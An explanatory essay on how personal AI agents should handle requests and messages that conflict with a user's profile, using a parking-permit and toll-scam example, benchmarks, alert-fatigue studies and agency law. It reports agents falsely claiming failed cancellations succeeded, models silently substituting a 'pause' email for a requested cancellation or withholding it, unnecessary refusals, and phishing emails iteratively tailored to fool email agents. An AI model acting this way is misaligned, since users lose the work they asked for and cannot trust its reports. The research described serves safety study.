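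Across all eight categories, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. The models did best when a necessary tool was missing (67%). Some models made irreversible changes too early. Seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the problem before they failed, in the three categories where the reason to stop appears only during the work: conflicting evidence, a failed tool and a newly discovered risk. In 74% of these failures, the model carried on after receiving a tool result that showed the problem. Zhao and colleagues' earlier models behaved similarly when they cited a count of two and then cancelled a reservation. An agent should therefore not rely on the model to stop once it has the information. The software around the model can require a mark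 for every precondition and block the action until the agent has settled or asked about each one, much as the Grounding Layer blocks actions that the user hasn't agreed to.

Blocking too many requests can also keep an assistant from completing tasks it should. When Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in different agent software, it stopped correctly in 92% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79%, but it completed only 70% of the tasks where it should have acted, down from 76%. Each model ran each task only once in the main test, and all the models tested are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, which may do better.

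### Requirements that the request leaves out

Even if every precondition holds, an agent can carry out a request in a way the principal would not want. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents can work out such unstated requirements in 205 scenarios, most of them set on a simulated iPhone. In each scenario, the request sounds simple, but information on the device changes how the agent should carry it out.

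In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent has to combine the stereo channels and centre the balance, which is set far to one side. Combining the channels pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to press play again.

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. On average, it met 72.7% of a scenario's requirements, so many of its failures were partial. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures from all the models and found three common patterns. Agents acted without looking for relevant information, turned on a main feature but missed settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Giving the models more time to reason improved results by at most 1.5 percentage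 points.

These scores probably understate how well agents do in everyday use, because the researchers discarded any scenario that all of their test models passed and did not let the agents ask the user anything. Some of the requirements are also debatable. *Implicit Intelligence and Agent‑as‑a-World* (Sirdeshmukh, 2025), an earlier description of the project, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to mute the phone during a doctor's appointment. The agent is supposed to silence an alarm set for the middle of the appointment as well, because the user has probably forgotten about it. But the user might have set that alarm on purpose, for instance as a reminder to take medicine, and the agent could find out by asking if the test allowed it.

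The parking permit could have an unstated requirement of this kind. Suppose the renewal form fills in last year's number plate, but Ines's employer has since given her a different car. All the preconditions hold, because she lives in the zone, has a permit and has a car to park. If the agent submits the form unchanged, the renewal will succeed, but the permit will cover a car she no longer drives. The agent should compare the plate with recent messages from her employer before it submits the form. If the messages don't show which car she drives, it should ask her.

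## Deciding whether to raise a mismatch with the principal

Sometimes an agent checks everything it can and still doesn't know whether a precondition is true. Suppose the page that lists Ines's parking permits is down, but her agent could still pay the €40 renewal fee (all figures about Ines are illustrative). The agent has inferred that she owns no car and has found no sign that she uses anyone else's. It can raise a *flag* by telling her, before or while acting, that a precondition seems false. A *false flag* is a flag about a precondition that is actually true.

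The agent has four options.

| Option | What the agent does about the permit | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Pays the fee and confirms the renewal | Ines gets what she asked for at once | She may never notice that she paid for nothing |
| Act and mention it | Pays, then tells her that it found no car and how to cancel | There is no delay | She may read the message too late to cancel |
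| Ask first | Asks which car the permit is for, then pays | She can catch a mistake before it costs anything | She has to stop and answer, and the permit may lapse in the meantime |
| Decline | Does not pay, and tells her why | The money is safe | The agent has made a decision that was hers |

Acting silently is often right, because Ines's request is good evidence that there is a car. The agent should rarely decline because of an inference alone, since asking her prevents most of the same losses and leaves the decision to her. It should decline if the action would seriously harm someone or cannot work, for example because the city has no permit on file to renew. So it usually has to choose among the first three options.

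### A rule for asking

The choice between acting silently and asking depends on four quantities: the chance p that the precondition is false, the loss L if the agent acts anyway, the chance r that asking prevents that loss, and the cost c of interrupting the principal. The expected costs are

act silently: p × L
ask first: p × (1 − r) × L + c

Asking is cheaper when

p × r × L > c

The chance r is below 1 because Ines may answer "yes" without noticing her mistake. Suppose r is 0.8 and an interruption costs €0.50, which is two minutes of her time at €15 an hour. The agent should then ask her whenever p is above the threshold in the table.

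| Loss if the agent is wrong | Ask if the chance of a false precondition is above |
|---|---|
| €2 | 31% |
| €10 | 6.3% |
| €40 | 1.6% |
| €400 | 0.16% |

The agent must estimate p after taking the request into account, so it cannot reuse its earlier 0.97 for "no car". If the chance that there is no car to cover is now 10%, asking saves an expected €3.20 and costs €0.50, so the agent should ask. It should still ask if an interruption cost six times as much, so rough estimates are often good enough. If the fee were €2, asking would save only €0.16, and the agent should pay without asking.

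The loss can include things other than money, such as a deleted file or a disclosed illness. The downside of asking also includes any harm from waiting. If the permit expires at midnight and Ines is on a flight, waiting for her reply may lead to a parking fine.

If the principal can undo the action, mentioning the doubt afterwards may be better than asking first or staying silent. Suppose Ines can get the €40 back within a day, a short note takes €0.10 worth of her attention, and there is a 60% chance that she reads it in time. With the other figures unchanged, the agent should act silently if p is below 0.4%, act and mention the doubt if p is between 0.4% and 5%, and ask first if p is above 5%. If the fee is not refundable, a note afterwards saves nothing, and the threshold for asking is 1.6% again.

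Eric Horvitz used similar reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a person's email and estimated how likely they were to want help scheduling a meeting. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If the probability was in the middle, it asked whether they wanted help, and if it was high, it opened the calendar to prepare an appointment. Horvitz derived the two thresholds from the value of each outcome, such as acting when the person did not want help. Doing nothing was LookOut's natural default because nobody had requested its help, but Ines's agent has a request, so its default is to act unless it has a reason to stop.

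LookOut also timed its offers to how long the person usually took to read a message. An agent can similarly make a question less disruptive by holding it until Ines next opens the chat, provided nothing expires before then.

### The base-rate problem

Most requests make sense, so even a fairly accurate agent will raise more false flags than justified ones. Suppose Ines's agent takes 200 actions a month, two of which have a false precondition. It catches 80% of those and raises a false flag on 5% of the rest:

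justified flags: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6
false flags: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

That is about 12 flags a month, of which 14% are right. By the rule, such a flag is still worth raising if the loss is above about €4.50. But this assumes that Ines reads each one carefully. If she gets so many false flags that she starts approving everything and r falls to 0.2, the loss has to be above about €18. A flag about a trivial sum can therefore make a later one about a large sum less effective, and the agent should count this as part of the cost of interrupting her.

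Much of the evidence that people stop heeding frequent warnings, known as alert fatigue, comes from medicine. In a review titled *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because the alert did not matter for that patient. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders for the same patient also made them less likely to accept.

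People ignore some warnings more than others. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million web browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. One possible reason is that Firefox could remember an exception, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings. In both browsers, people clicked through at most about a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing.

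None of these people were dealing with a personal agent, which may send fewer flags and knows more about their situation. The results still suggest that an agent should avoid repeating a flag the principal has already answered, and should run any read-only check before it interrupts. Suppose such checks removed 90% of Ines's false flags but also 10% of her justified ones. She would then get about 2.4 flags a month instead of 12, and 59% of them would be justified. The agent would catch slightly fewer mistakes, but she would be more likely to read what it sends.

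### Questions that feel patronising

Ines knows whether she has a car, so she may find it patronising if the agent questions her request. The agent can reduce this problem by asking for a fact it needs, such as the number plate, without questioning her reasons or whether she should keep a car in the centre of Porto.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) measured what can happen when an assistant questions a decision. In the experiment, 360 people in the United States managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with a scripted AI assistant to write a letter encouraging others to invest. The lead investor then withdrew $6,000, and all the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's reply varied between groups.

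| The assistant's reply | Sent a letter | Sent a letter that cancelled the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether to give its view or go ahead | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly opposed the decision | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Reopened the decision without citing the participant's earlier reasons | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Reopened the decision by citing the participant's main earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
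| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without saying so | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Even asking permission to comment reduced the share who went ahead by almost 28 percentage points. A factual question would probably have a smaller effect. The offer of an opinion invited participants to reconsider, and they also had to take an extra step to get the letter. Some who stopped may have been glad they did, since 43% of the participants whose assistant complied later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it.

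Still, a question can lead someone to drop a correct request, and the simple rule ignores this. Suppose a question makes Ines abandon 5% of her correct requests, and the permit is worth €40 to her. The agent should then ask only if

p × 0.8 × 40 > 0.50 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 40

This raises the threshold for the €40 permit from 1.6% to 7.4%. The agent should still ask at a 10% chance of a mistake, but that chance is now much closer to the threshold.

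The silent change in the last row of the table was the most damaging. Three quarters of that group sent the assistant's suspension letter, and 11 of those 45 people said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. They rated the assistant as hardly more questioning than the one that had complied. Ines's agent would be making the same kind of silent change if it assumed she had no car, bought her a bus pass, and then reported that her parking was sorted out.

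Yang also found such behaviour in real models. Six models each discussed with a simulated executive whether it had been right to remove an employee. The executive then requested a document that went against the position they had developed together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the document in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier discussion, the five models Yang could still test always supplied it. Of the 197 documents the models wrote after the discussion, 71 contained unrequested changes, such as an added apology.

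In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models did as asked in only 9 of 90 responses. In another 36, they wrote an email announcing a pause or delay instead, and in the remaining 45 they withheld the email. They had formed their view of the user within one long conversation, so a profile an agent stored over months may have a different effect.

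The models could also wait to give their opinion until the executive asked for it. When asked, they gave one based on the earlier discussion in 268 of 270 cases, including cases where the model had supplied the document without objecting.

Yang concludes that a permissible current instruction should outrank the assistant's understanding of the user, and that the assistant should disclose, outside the document itself, any significant departure. A user can also authorise the assistant to hold them to an earlier rule. One programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and he was pleased. Ines could likewise tell her agent to check with her before every payment above €100.

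### Flags that reveal what the agent has read

If the agent mentions missing insurance payments when it raises the mismatch, Ines will learn that it has searched her bank statements, and she may feel watched. But if it stays silent, she won't know about the search, so she can't object to it or disconnect the account. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were least comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which is another reason to explain the evidence early.

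The agent has to consider who else will see the flag. If Ines reads her messages on a shared tablet, a note about a clinic payment could reveal something she has kept from her family. The agent can say that something in her records does not fit the request, and show the details only when she opens them. It should not search further into sensitive records just to make a flag more convincing.

### How well agents choose

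Brown and colleagues tested whether models choose a suitable response when a request conflicts with the user's circumstances. In 1,463 of the 4,810 cases in their P-ContextBench, an invented user makes a request, and the model has to infer a relevant constraint from messages and calendar entries, then comply, warn, ask, suggest something else or refuse. For example, when a user who feels fine asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days, the model is expected to advise against it and suggest asking the doctor.

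The models received all the records directly, so they did not have to search for them. The table gives average scores, which include credit for partly correct answers.

| Task | Number of cases | Four cheaper models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet fully correct in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one source | 662 | 76% to 89% | 95% | 85% |
| Combine two sources | 662 | 58% to 75% | 86% | 59% |
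| Track a change over time | 663 | 39% to 51% | 73% | 31% |
| Infer a personal pattern | 1,360 | 47% to 59% | 75% | 32% |
| Decide how to act | 1,463 | 36% to 55% | 64% | 5% |

Scores fell from nearly perfect for single facts to 64% for decisions about actions. The cheaper models were fully correct in all three runs on at most 3% of the action cases. This low consistency is partly due to strict scoring. If Sonnet had been fully correct on 64% of cases in each run, and the runs were independent, it would have been fully correct in all three runs on at least 26% of cases. The actual figure was 5%, so many of its points must have come from partly correct answers.

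Of the models' failures on action cases, 38% involved not recognising a constraint properly, 14% an unnecessary refusal, 9% an unsafe action, and 7% a mistake about asking for clarification. Telling models to be more cautious could reduce unsafe actions but increase unnecessary refusals.

The answer key also depends on judgements that users may not share. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, a person with diabetes wants to buy chocolate, and the model should consider a warning, a question or an alternative. But the person might want the chocolate as a present or to keep for low blood sugar. Human annotators agreed with the automatic scoring in over 95% of the 300 cases they checked, but the users were invented, so nobody could check whether they would have wanted a warning.

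*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agents ask necessary and unnecessary questions. The agents booked flights, restaurant tables and other services for a simulated user who had set rules about when to ask, such as before sharing certain personal details or spending above a limit. A booking counted as successful if the agent chose the right option, followed the rules, shared no unnecessary details and reported accurately what it had done. The table shows four of the 17 open-weight models and three simple programs that Liu wrote for comparison.

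| Agent | Successful bookings | Required questions asked | Unnecessary questions per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% | 82% | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 70% | 0.17 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 66% | 2.44 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12% | 23% | 2.84 |
| Program that asks only when the rules require it | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Program that asks before every step | 100% | 100% | 2.12 |
| Program that never asks | 51% | 0% | 0 |

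Models with more successful bookings tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (rank correlation −0.67). This was partly because weak models repeated themselves. Two thirds of Qwen3.5-2B's unnecessary questions were ones it had already asked. Without the two models that repeated questions most, the correlation was −0.61. Better models can therefore improve on both measures at once, whereas the rule with p, r, L and c only sets the best balance for a given level of accuracy.

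Even when the user's notes said that a preference was undecided and told the agent to ask before booking, the models asked in only 46% of cases. Telling two of the models to ask when unsure, or not to bother the user, changed the number of unnecessary questions by at most 0.3 per booking. A simple program followed all the rules, so an agent's builder could put fixed rules, such as a spending limit, into the software around the model.

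Liu also tested how agents reported their actions when a company made a subscription hard to cancel. Agents failed to cancel in 440 cases, and in 184 of those they told the user they had succeeded. A principal who relies on such reports may not realise that anything is left to fix, so "act and mention it" is safe only if the software checks the report against what happened. Liu's simulated user always answered correctly and never tired of questions, so the benchmark cannot show how many questions a real person would tolerate.

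Agents also differ in whether they mention their assumptions. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models three times on 86 everyday tasks and used another model to classify their behaviour. When information was missing, the larger GPT and Claude models usually stated their assumptions, while Google's and Qwen's models more often filled the gap without asking or telling the user. Ines could have the problem that the paper gives as an example, in which someone who relies on public transport books accommodation based on a travel plan and only then discovers that the plan assumes access to a car.

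An agent's builder should not rely on a model's own account of what it does. Song and colleagues asked 14 of the models how they typically handle missing information. The models said they proceed with stated assumptions in 62% of their answers, but they did so in only 36% of the tasks where the question applied. Prompts did not reliably change how models handled missing information. When the researchers told two Gemma models to use the approach each used least, its frequency rose from 1.6% to 11.6% for the larger model and did not change for the smaller one. Simply telling a model to state its assumptions may work better, but the researchers did not test this.

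### Agency law and the laboratories' guidelines

Human agents, such as brokers and lawyers, have a legal duty to tell their principals certain facts. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which American courts often consult, agents must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they know or should know, if they have reason to think the principal would want them or if the facts are material to the agents' work. The principal can change this duty by agreement, and agents need not pass on facts if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else.

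A human assistant who noticed that Ines seemed to have no car would therefore probably have to mention it before paying for a parking permit. The duty concerns facts, so the assistant should report that three years of statements show no car insurance, rather than the conclusion that Ines has no car. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them and so places no duty on them, but it is still a useful model for deciding what an AI assistant should disclose.

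The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to clean up a desktop.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new subsection covers how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models should also be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. This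 supports Ines's agent using the profile to notice the missing car, telling her how uncertain it is, and letting her decide.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models do not yet fully follow it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives models little guidance on difficult cases. A permit request with a 10% chance of being a mistake is one such difficult case.

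The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is closer to the duty in agency law. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the principal's final decision. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker result as what the user wanted. This would rule out a silent substitution like the one in Yang's experiment.

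Because interruptions can slow long tasks, Anthropic also says Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. This matches the rule that an assistant should ask more readily when the possible loss is larger or harder to reverse.

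The Restatement addresses the burden of interrupting the principal only through the general idea of reasonable effort, and neither company gives a numerical threshold for when to ask. An agent's builder has to choose one and could let principals adjust it. Ines might want to be asked about every payment above €100 but not about smaller ones.

### Wording a flag

"You don't own a car. Are you sure you want to renew this permit?" is a bad way to raise the mismatch. It presents an inference as a fact, and Ines can answer "yes" without giving the agent any new information. It also sounds as though she has to justify herself.

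In a better flag, the agent states what it found and where it looked, so that Ines can spot what it missed. It then asks for a detail that would settle the matter or offers specific choices, which should include going ahead as requested, if possible. The flag should be short, with the full list of searches available if she wants it. The agent should not treat her silence as approval.

| Situation | Possible wording |
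|---|---|
| Asking before renewing the permit | "I can renew your parking permit for €40. I found no car insurance or fuel payments in your current account, and the city's permit page is down. Which car is it for? I can also renew it with last year's details." |
| Asking which broker she means | "I found no Halden account in your main inbox or current account since December 2023, but I did find statements from Haldane. Do you mean Haldane, or do you have a Halden account that I can't see?" |
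| Acting and mentioning a doubt | "I've renewed your parking permit with last year's number plate, because I found nothing newer. If you've changed cars, you can correct it free of charge until Friday." |
| Declining because the action cannot work | "The city lists no parking permit in your name at this address, so I couldn't renew one. I can apply for a new permit, search for one under another address, or leave it." |
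| Raising something sensitive on a shared screen | "One of your records doesn't seem to fit this booking. You can open the details privately, or tell me to go ahead." |

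## Messages from others that assume an account or possession

The text demanding payment of a road toll also conflicts with Ines's profile, because it implies she has been driving. But a stranger sent it, so it is much weaker evidence that she has a car than her own request for a parking permit. Someone who writes about "your car" or "your account" may know nothing about her and can send the same message to a million people at almost no cost.

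### The toll text

Suppose 30% of the toll texts that car owners receive are genuine, and scammers write to everyone alike (all the figures about Ines are illustrative). For every seven fake texts, an owner then gets three genuine ones, and someone without a car gets none. Ines's agent has put the chance that she owns a car at 3%, so for every seven fake texts it should expect 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 genuine ones:

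0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 7) = 0.013

Only about 1.3% of such texts to someone like Ines are genuine.

The text is also very weak evidence that she has a car. Car owners get ten toll texts for every seven that other people get, so one text raises the probability from 3% to 4.2%. With the same mix of genuine and fake messages, an email about "your Halden account" would raise the chance that she has one from 0.3% to 0.4%, whereas her own request to sell her Halden shares raised it to 76%.

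Now suppose her calendar shows that she collected a rental car on the weekend the text mentions. If this makes it 90% likely that she was driving, and people in rental cars get as many genuine texts as owners, the agent should expect 2.7 genuine texts for every seven fake ones:

2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 7) = 0.28

The entry "owns no car" is still correct, but it is no longer much evidence about the toll. The 28% may be too high, because the rental company might pay the toll and charge her card later.

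Even if Ines rented a car, the text is probably fake, so the agent should not pay through it, but it shouldn't ignore it either. If an unpaid toll leads to a €50 fine, the expected cost of ignoring the text is about €0.60 without the rental and €14 with it. An agent that can look up the toll on the operator's own website should do so in both cases. If Ines would have to phone the operator herself, the call is probably worth her time only with the rental.

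Toll scams are common in the United States. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* lists 59,271 complaints about them, with reported losses of $129,624. That is about $2 per complaint, so most people who complained had probably not paid. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, says reports of scammers posing as government bodies rose 40% in 2025, partly because of messages about overdue tolls. Neither agency counts genuine toll texts, so their figures can't replace the assumed 30%. An agent's builder could estimate that percentage from the texts its agents have checked.

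### Five explanations for the mismatch

The toll text is most likely a scam, but other messages can have different explanations. Suppose Ines gets an email saying that her yearly Halden statement is ready, and her agent confirms that Halden sent it. The email is now good evidence that an account exists, but the account may not be hers. The table shows how the agent could tell the explanations apart.

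| Explanation | What a check might show | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | The company did not send the message | Report it as phishing and leave the profile unchanged |
| Mail meant for someone else | The account belongs to another Ines, who mistyped her email address | Tell the company that the address is wrong, and stay out of the account |
| Account opened by fraud | The account has Ines's name and tax number, but she did not open it | Tell her at once, so that she can have the company freeze it and look for other accounts in her name |
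| Forgotten account | Someone opened the account 15 years ago with her old address | Ask her, and add it to the profile if she recognises it |
| New fact | A receipt or calendar entry supports the claim, such as a car rental | Confirm what she owes, then pay through the company's own website if she agrees |

Companies may refuse to discuss an account with an agent, in which case Ines has to make the enquiry herself.

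When Ines mistakenly receives mail about someone else's account, the agent could often get into that account by requesting a new password, because the reset link would arrive in her inbox. It must not do this, since the account isn't hers. It should also keep the other person's details out of her profile.

An agent could easily miss an account opened fraudulently. If it treated every mismatch as phishing, it would discard a genuine letter that could have alerted Ines. If it trusted the letter completely, it would record the account as hers, so later letters about it would not look odd. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 31,675 complaints about identity theft, up from 21,403 in 2024. Only some of these complaints concern new accounts, because the category also includes other misuse of personal details.

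The wording of the profile entry matters because "Ines has never opened a Halden account" can be true even if a Halden account exists in her name. An agent that stores only "no Halden account" can't make this distinction, which Ines would need to explain to the broker.

### How people use mismatches

People often start to detect phishing by noticing that a message doesn't fit their lives. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about fake emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts first tried to make sense of the email and relate it to other things in their lives, and noticed small discrepancies as they did so. Then something, usually a link asking them to act, made them think of phishing. They looked for technical proof only after that, and then deleted or reported the email.

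People without technical training do something similar. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 Americans, each of whom described one suspicious email. In 95% of cases, the email was unexpected. One person received a demand for payment from a company that normally paid them. Another got an email that appeared to come from Amazon, with the right name and address, about money owed for a purchase. They hadn't bought anything for a while, so they checked their account on Amazon's website and found no such order.

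Wash and colleagues describe knowledge of whether an email was expected as something "that only the user has and computers do not". An agent that reads someone's calendar, orders and past mail now has part of this knowledge, but it won't know about a conversation in the street or an order placed by phone.

The survey covered only emails that people had found suspicious, so it can't show how many genuine emails are also unexpected. The 95% therefore does not mean that an unexpected email is probably fake. One participant received a fraud alert with a phone number that did not match the one on file. They called it, but grew uneasy when the person who answered asked them to prove their identity, and hung up. When they called the company on a number they knew, they learned that the alert was genuine but badly written.

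### How email agents respond to phishing

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested whether AI email agents notice phishing and whether they comply with it. Each agent read one email and chose an action. Reporting, archiving or ignoring the email, or unsubscribing, counted as detection. Clicking a link, providing information or drafting an unsafe reply counted as compliance.

All six agents in the first test detected every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then had another model rewrite its instructions for generating phishing emails, using each agent's responses as feedback. The table shows how the agents handled the emails tailored to them.

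| Agent | Detected | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |

Each result comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so small differences mean little. But for the weaker agents, the gap between the old and tailored emails is too large to be due to chance.

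In a further test with nine other models and one shared set of emails, four models detected less than 10% of the phishing and complied with more than 45%. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least 91%. However, GPT-5.6 also reported five of the nine harmless emails, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported four. An agent that made the same mistake with Ines's inbox might report a genuine toll notice.

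*AgentPhishing* gave the agents a general instruction and the email, but no profile of the recipient and no calendar, contacts or earlier messages. The agents tended to miss emails that presented the request as the next step in work already under way. One of these referred to a Thursday meeting, and an agent with the recipient's calendar could have looked for that meeting. When Tan and colleagues replaced the references to ongoing work with appeals to authority and urgency, both agents they tried detected every email.

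Other researchers have given models information to compare a message with. *PiMRef* (2025) treats phishing detection as fact-checking, but it checks the sender's claimed identity rather than the sender's assumptions about the recipient. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) came closer to using a profile. The researchers had four models classify 500 emails, half of them phishing, with and without extra context. The context was five similar legitimate emails from the past and reports on whether the sender's domain and the links had a bad reputation.

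| Model | False alarms without context | False alarms with context | Phishing detected without context | Phishing detected with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama4-Scout | 12% | 4% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 6% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral-Saba | 36% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma2-9B | 40% | 32% | 100% | 100% |

The context therefore helped the models recognise legitimate mail but hardly changed their detection of phishing. Al Barwani and colleagues added the past emails and the reputation reports together, so the separate effect of each is unclear. The phishing came from public collections and internal security feeds, so the results may not hold for messages written to resemble one person's mail. The models also only labelled emails, and neither this study nor *AgentPhishing* tested whether an inferred fact such as "owns no car" makes an agent safer when it acts.

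### When a message fits the profile

A mismatch can make a message less likely to be genuine, but a match doesn't show that the message is genuine. In the toll example, even if the agent were certain that Ines had been driving, the text would still have a 70% chance of being fake. If a rental company's customer list leaked and scammers sent its recent customers five times as many texts as they sent other people, the chance that the text was genuine would fall from 30% to 8%.

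Scammers can learn enough about someone to make a message fit that person's circumstances. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines attacks that draw on people's public social media posts. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) notes that even an unfamiliar sender may seem plausible if the sender's role and the request fit the situation. The British security research centre CREST describes criminals who got into email accounts and sent homebuyers fake requests for their deposits. The emails looked exactly like the solicitor's and arrived when the buyers expected them. If Ines received one while buying a flat, every detail would match what her agent knew about the purchase.

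A fake message can work well when it fits the recipient. For *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash asked 31 university employees which of a few common technologies they used most, then sent each a fake IT department message about that technology. Sixteen tried to log in on the fake page. One woman noticed that the sender's name differed from those on the department's earlier emails, but she remembered that departments sometimes set up special addresses, and went ahead. An agent could explain away a mismatch in the same way, for instance by supposing that Ines had borrowed a car. Another employee asked his colleagues whether they had received the message. None had, so he concluded it was phishing.

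Software that relies on one sign of a genuine message has the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails. Some instructions told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the links. The best of these caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But when the attacker used one domain for both the address and the links, detection under such instructions fell by up to half, even though the models followed them correctly. An instruction to trust messages that fit the profile would have a similar flaw, because anyone who knew a few facts about Ines could write a message that fit.

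### What the agent should do

The same procedure works whether or not the message fits the profile:

1. Leave the message's links, phone numbers and attachments alone, and don't reply.
2. Check the claim through a channel known from elsewhere.
3. Tell the principal what the sender claimed and what the check showed.
4. Keep the sender's claim out of the profile.

Replying can do harm even if the agent refuses to pay. The reply "Ines doesn't own a car" would show the sender that the number is in use and reveal a fact from her profile.

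To check such a message, the agent could use the web address on an older bill that it knows is genuine, or a phone number printed on a bank card. The FTC similarly advises people who receive toll texts to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real. The agent should look for the toll or account itself rather than just confirm that the operator exists, because scammers use the names of real operators.

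The agent could list obvious fake texts for Ines once a week instead of interrupting her for each one. It could tell her immediately if she owes money, if a real company has an account in her name that she may not know about, or if it couldn't complete an important check.

Keeping claims out of the profile protects later decisions. Suppose the agent counted each toll text as separate evidence that Ines owns a car. Ten texts would raise its estimate from 3% to 52%, although a single scammer might have sent them all. The next demand would then seem to fit her profile. A scammer could exploit this by mentioning an account in one message and asking for payment in a later one.

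The agent can still record the message, as long as it attributes the claim to the sender. For example, it could write: "On 3 December 2026, someone texted from an unknown number demanding a toll. The operator's website showed none." If the same text arrives again, the agent can see that it has already checked this toll, and the note doesn't imply that Ines has a car.
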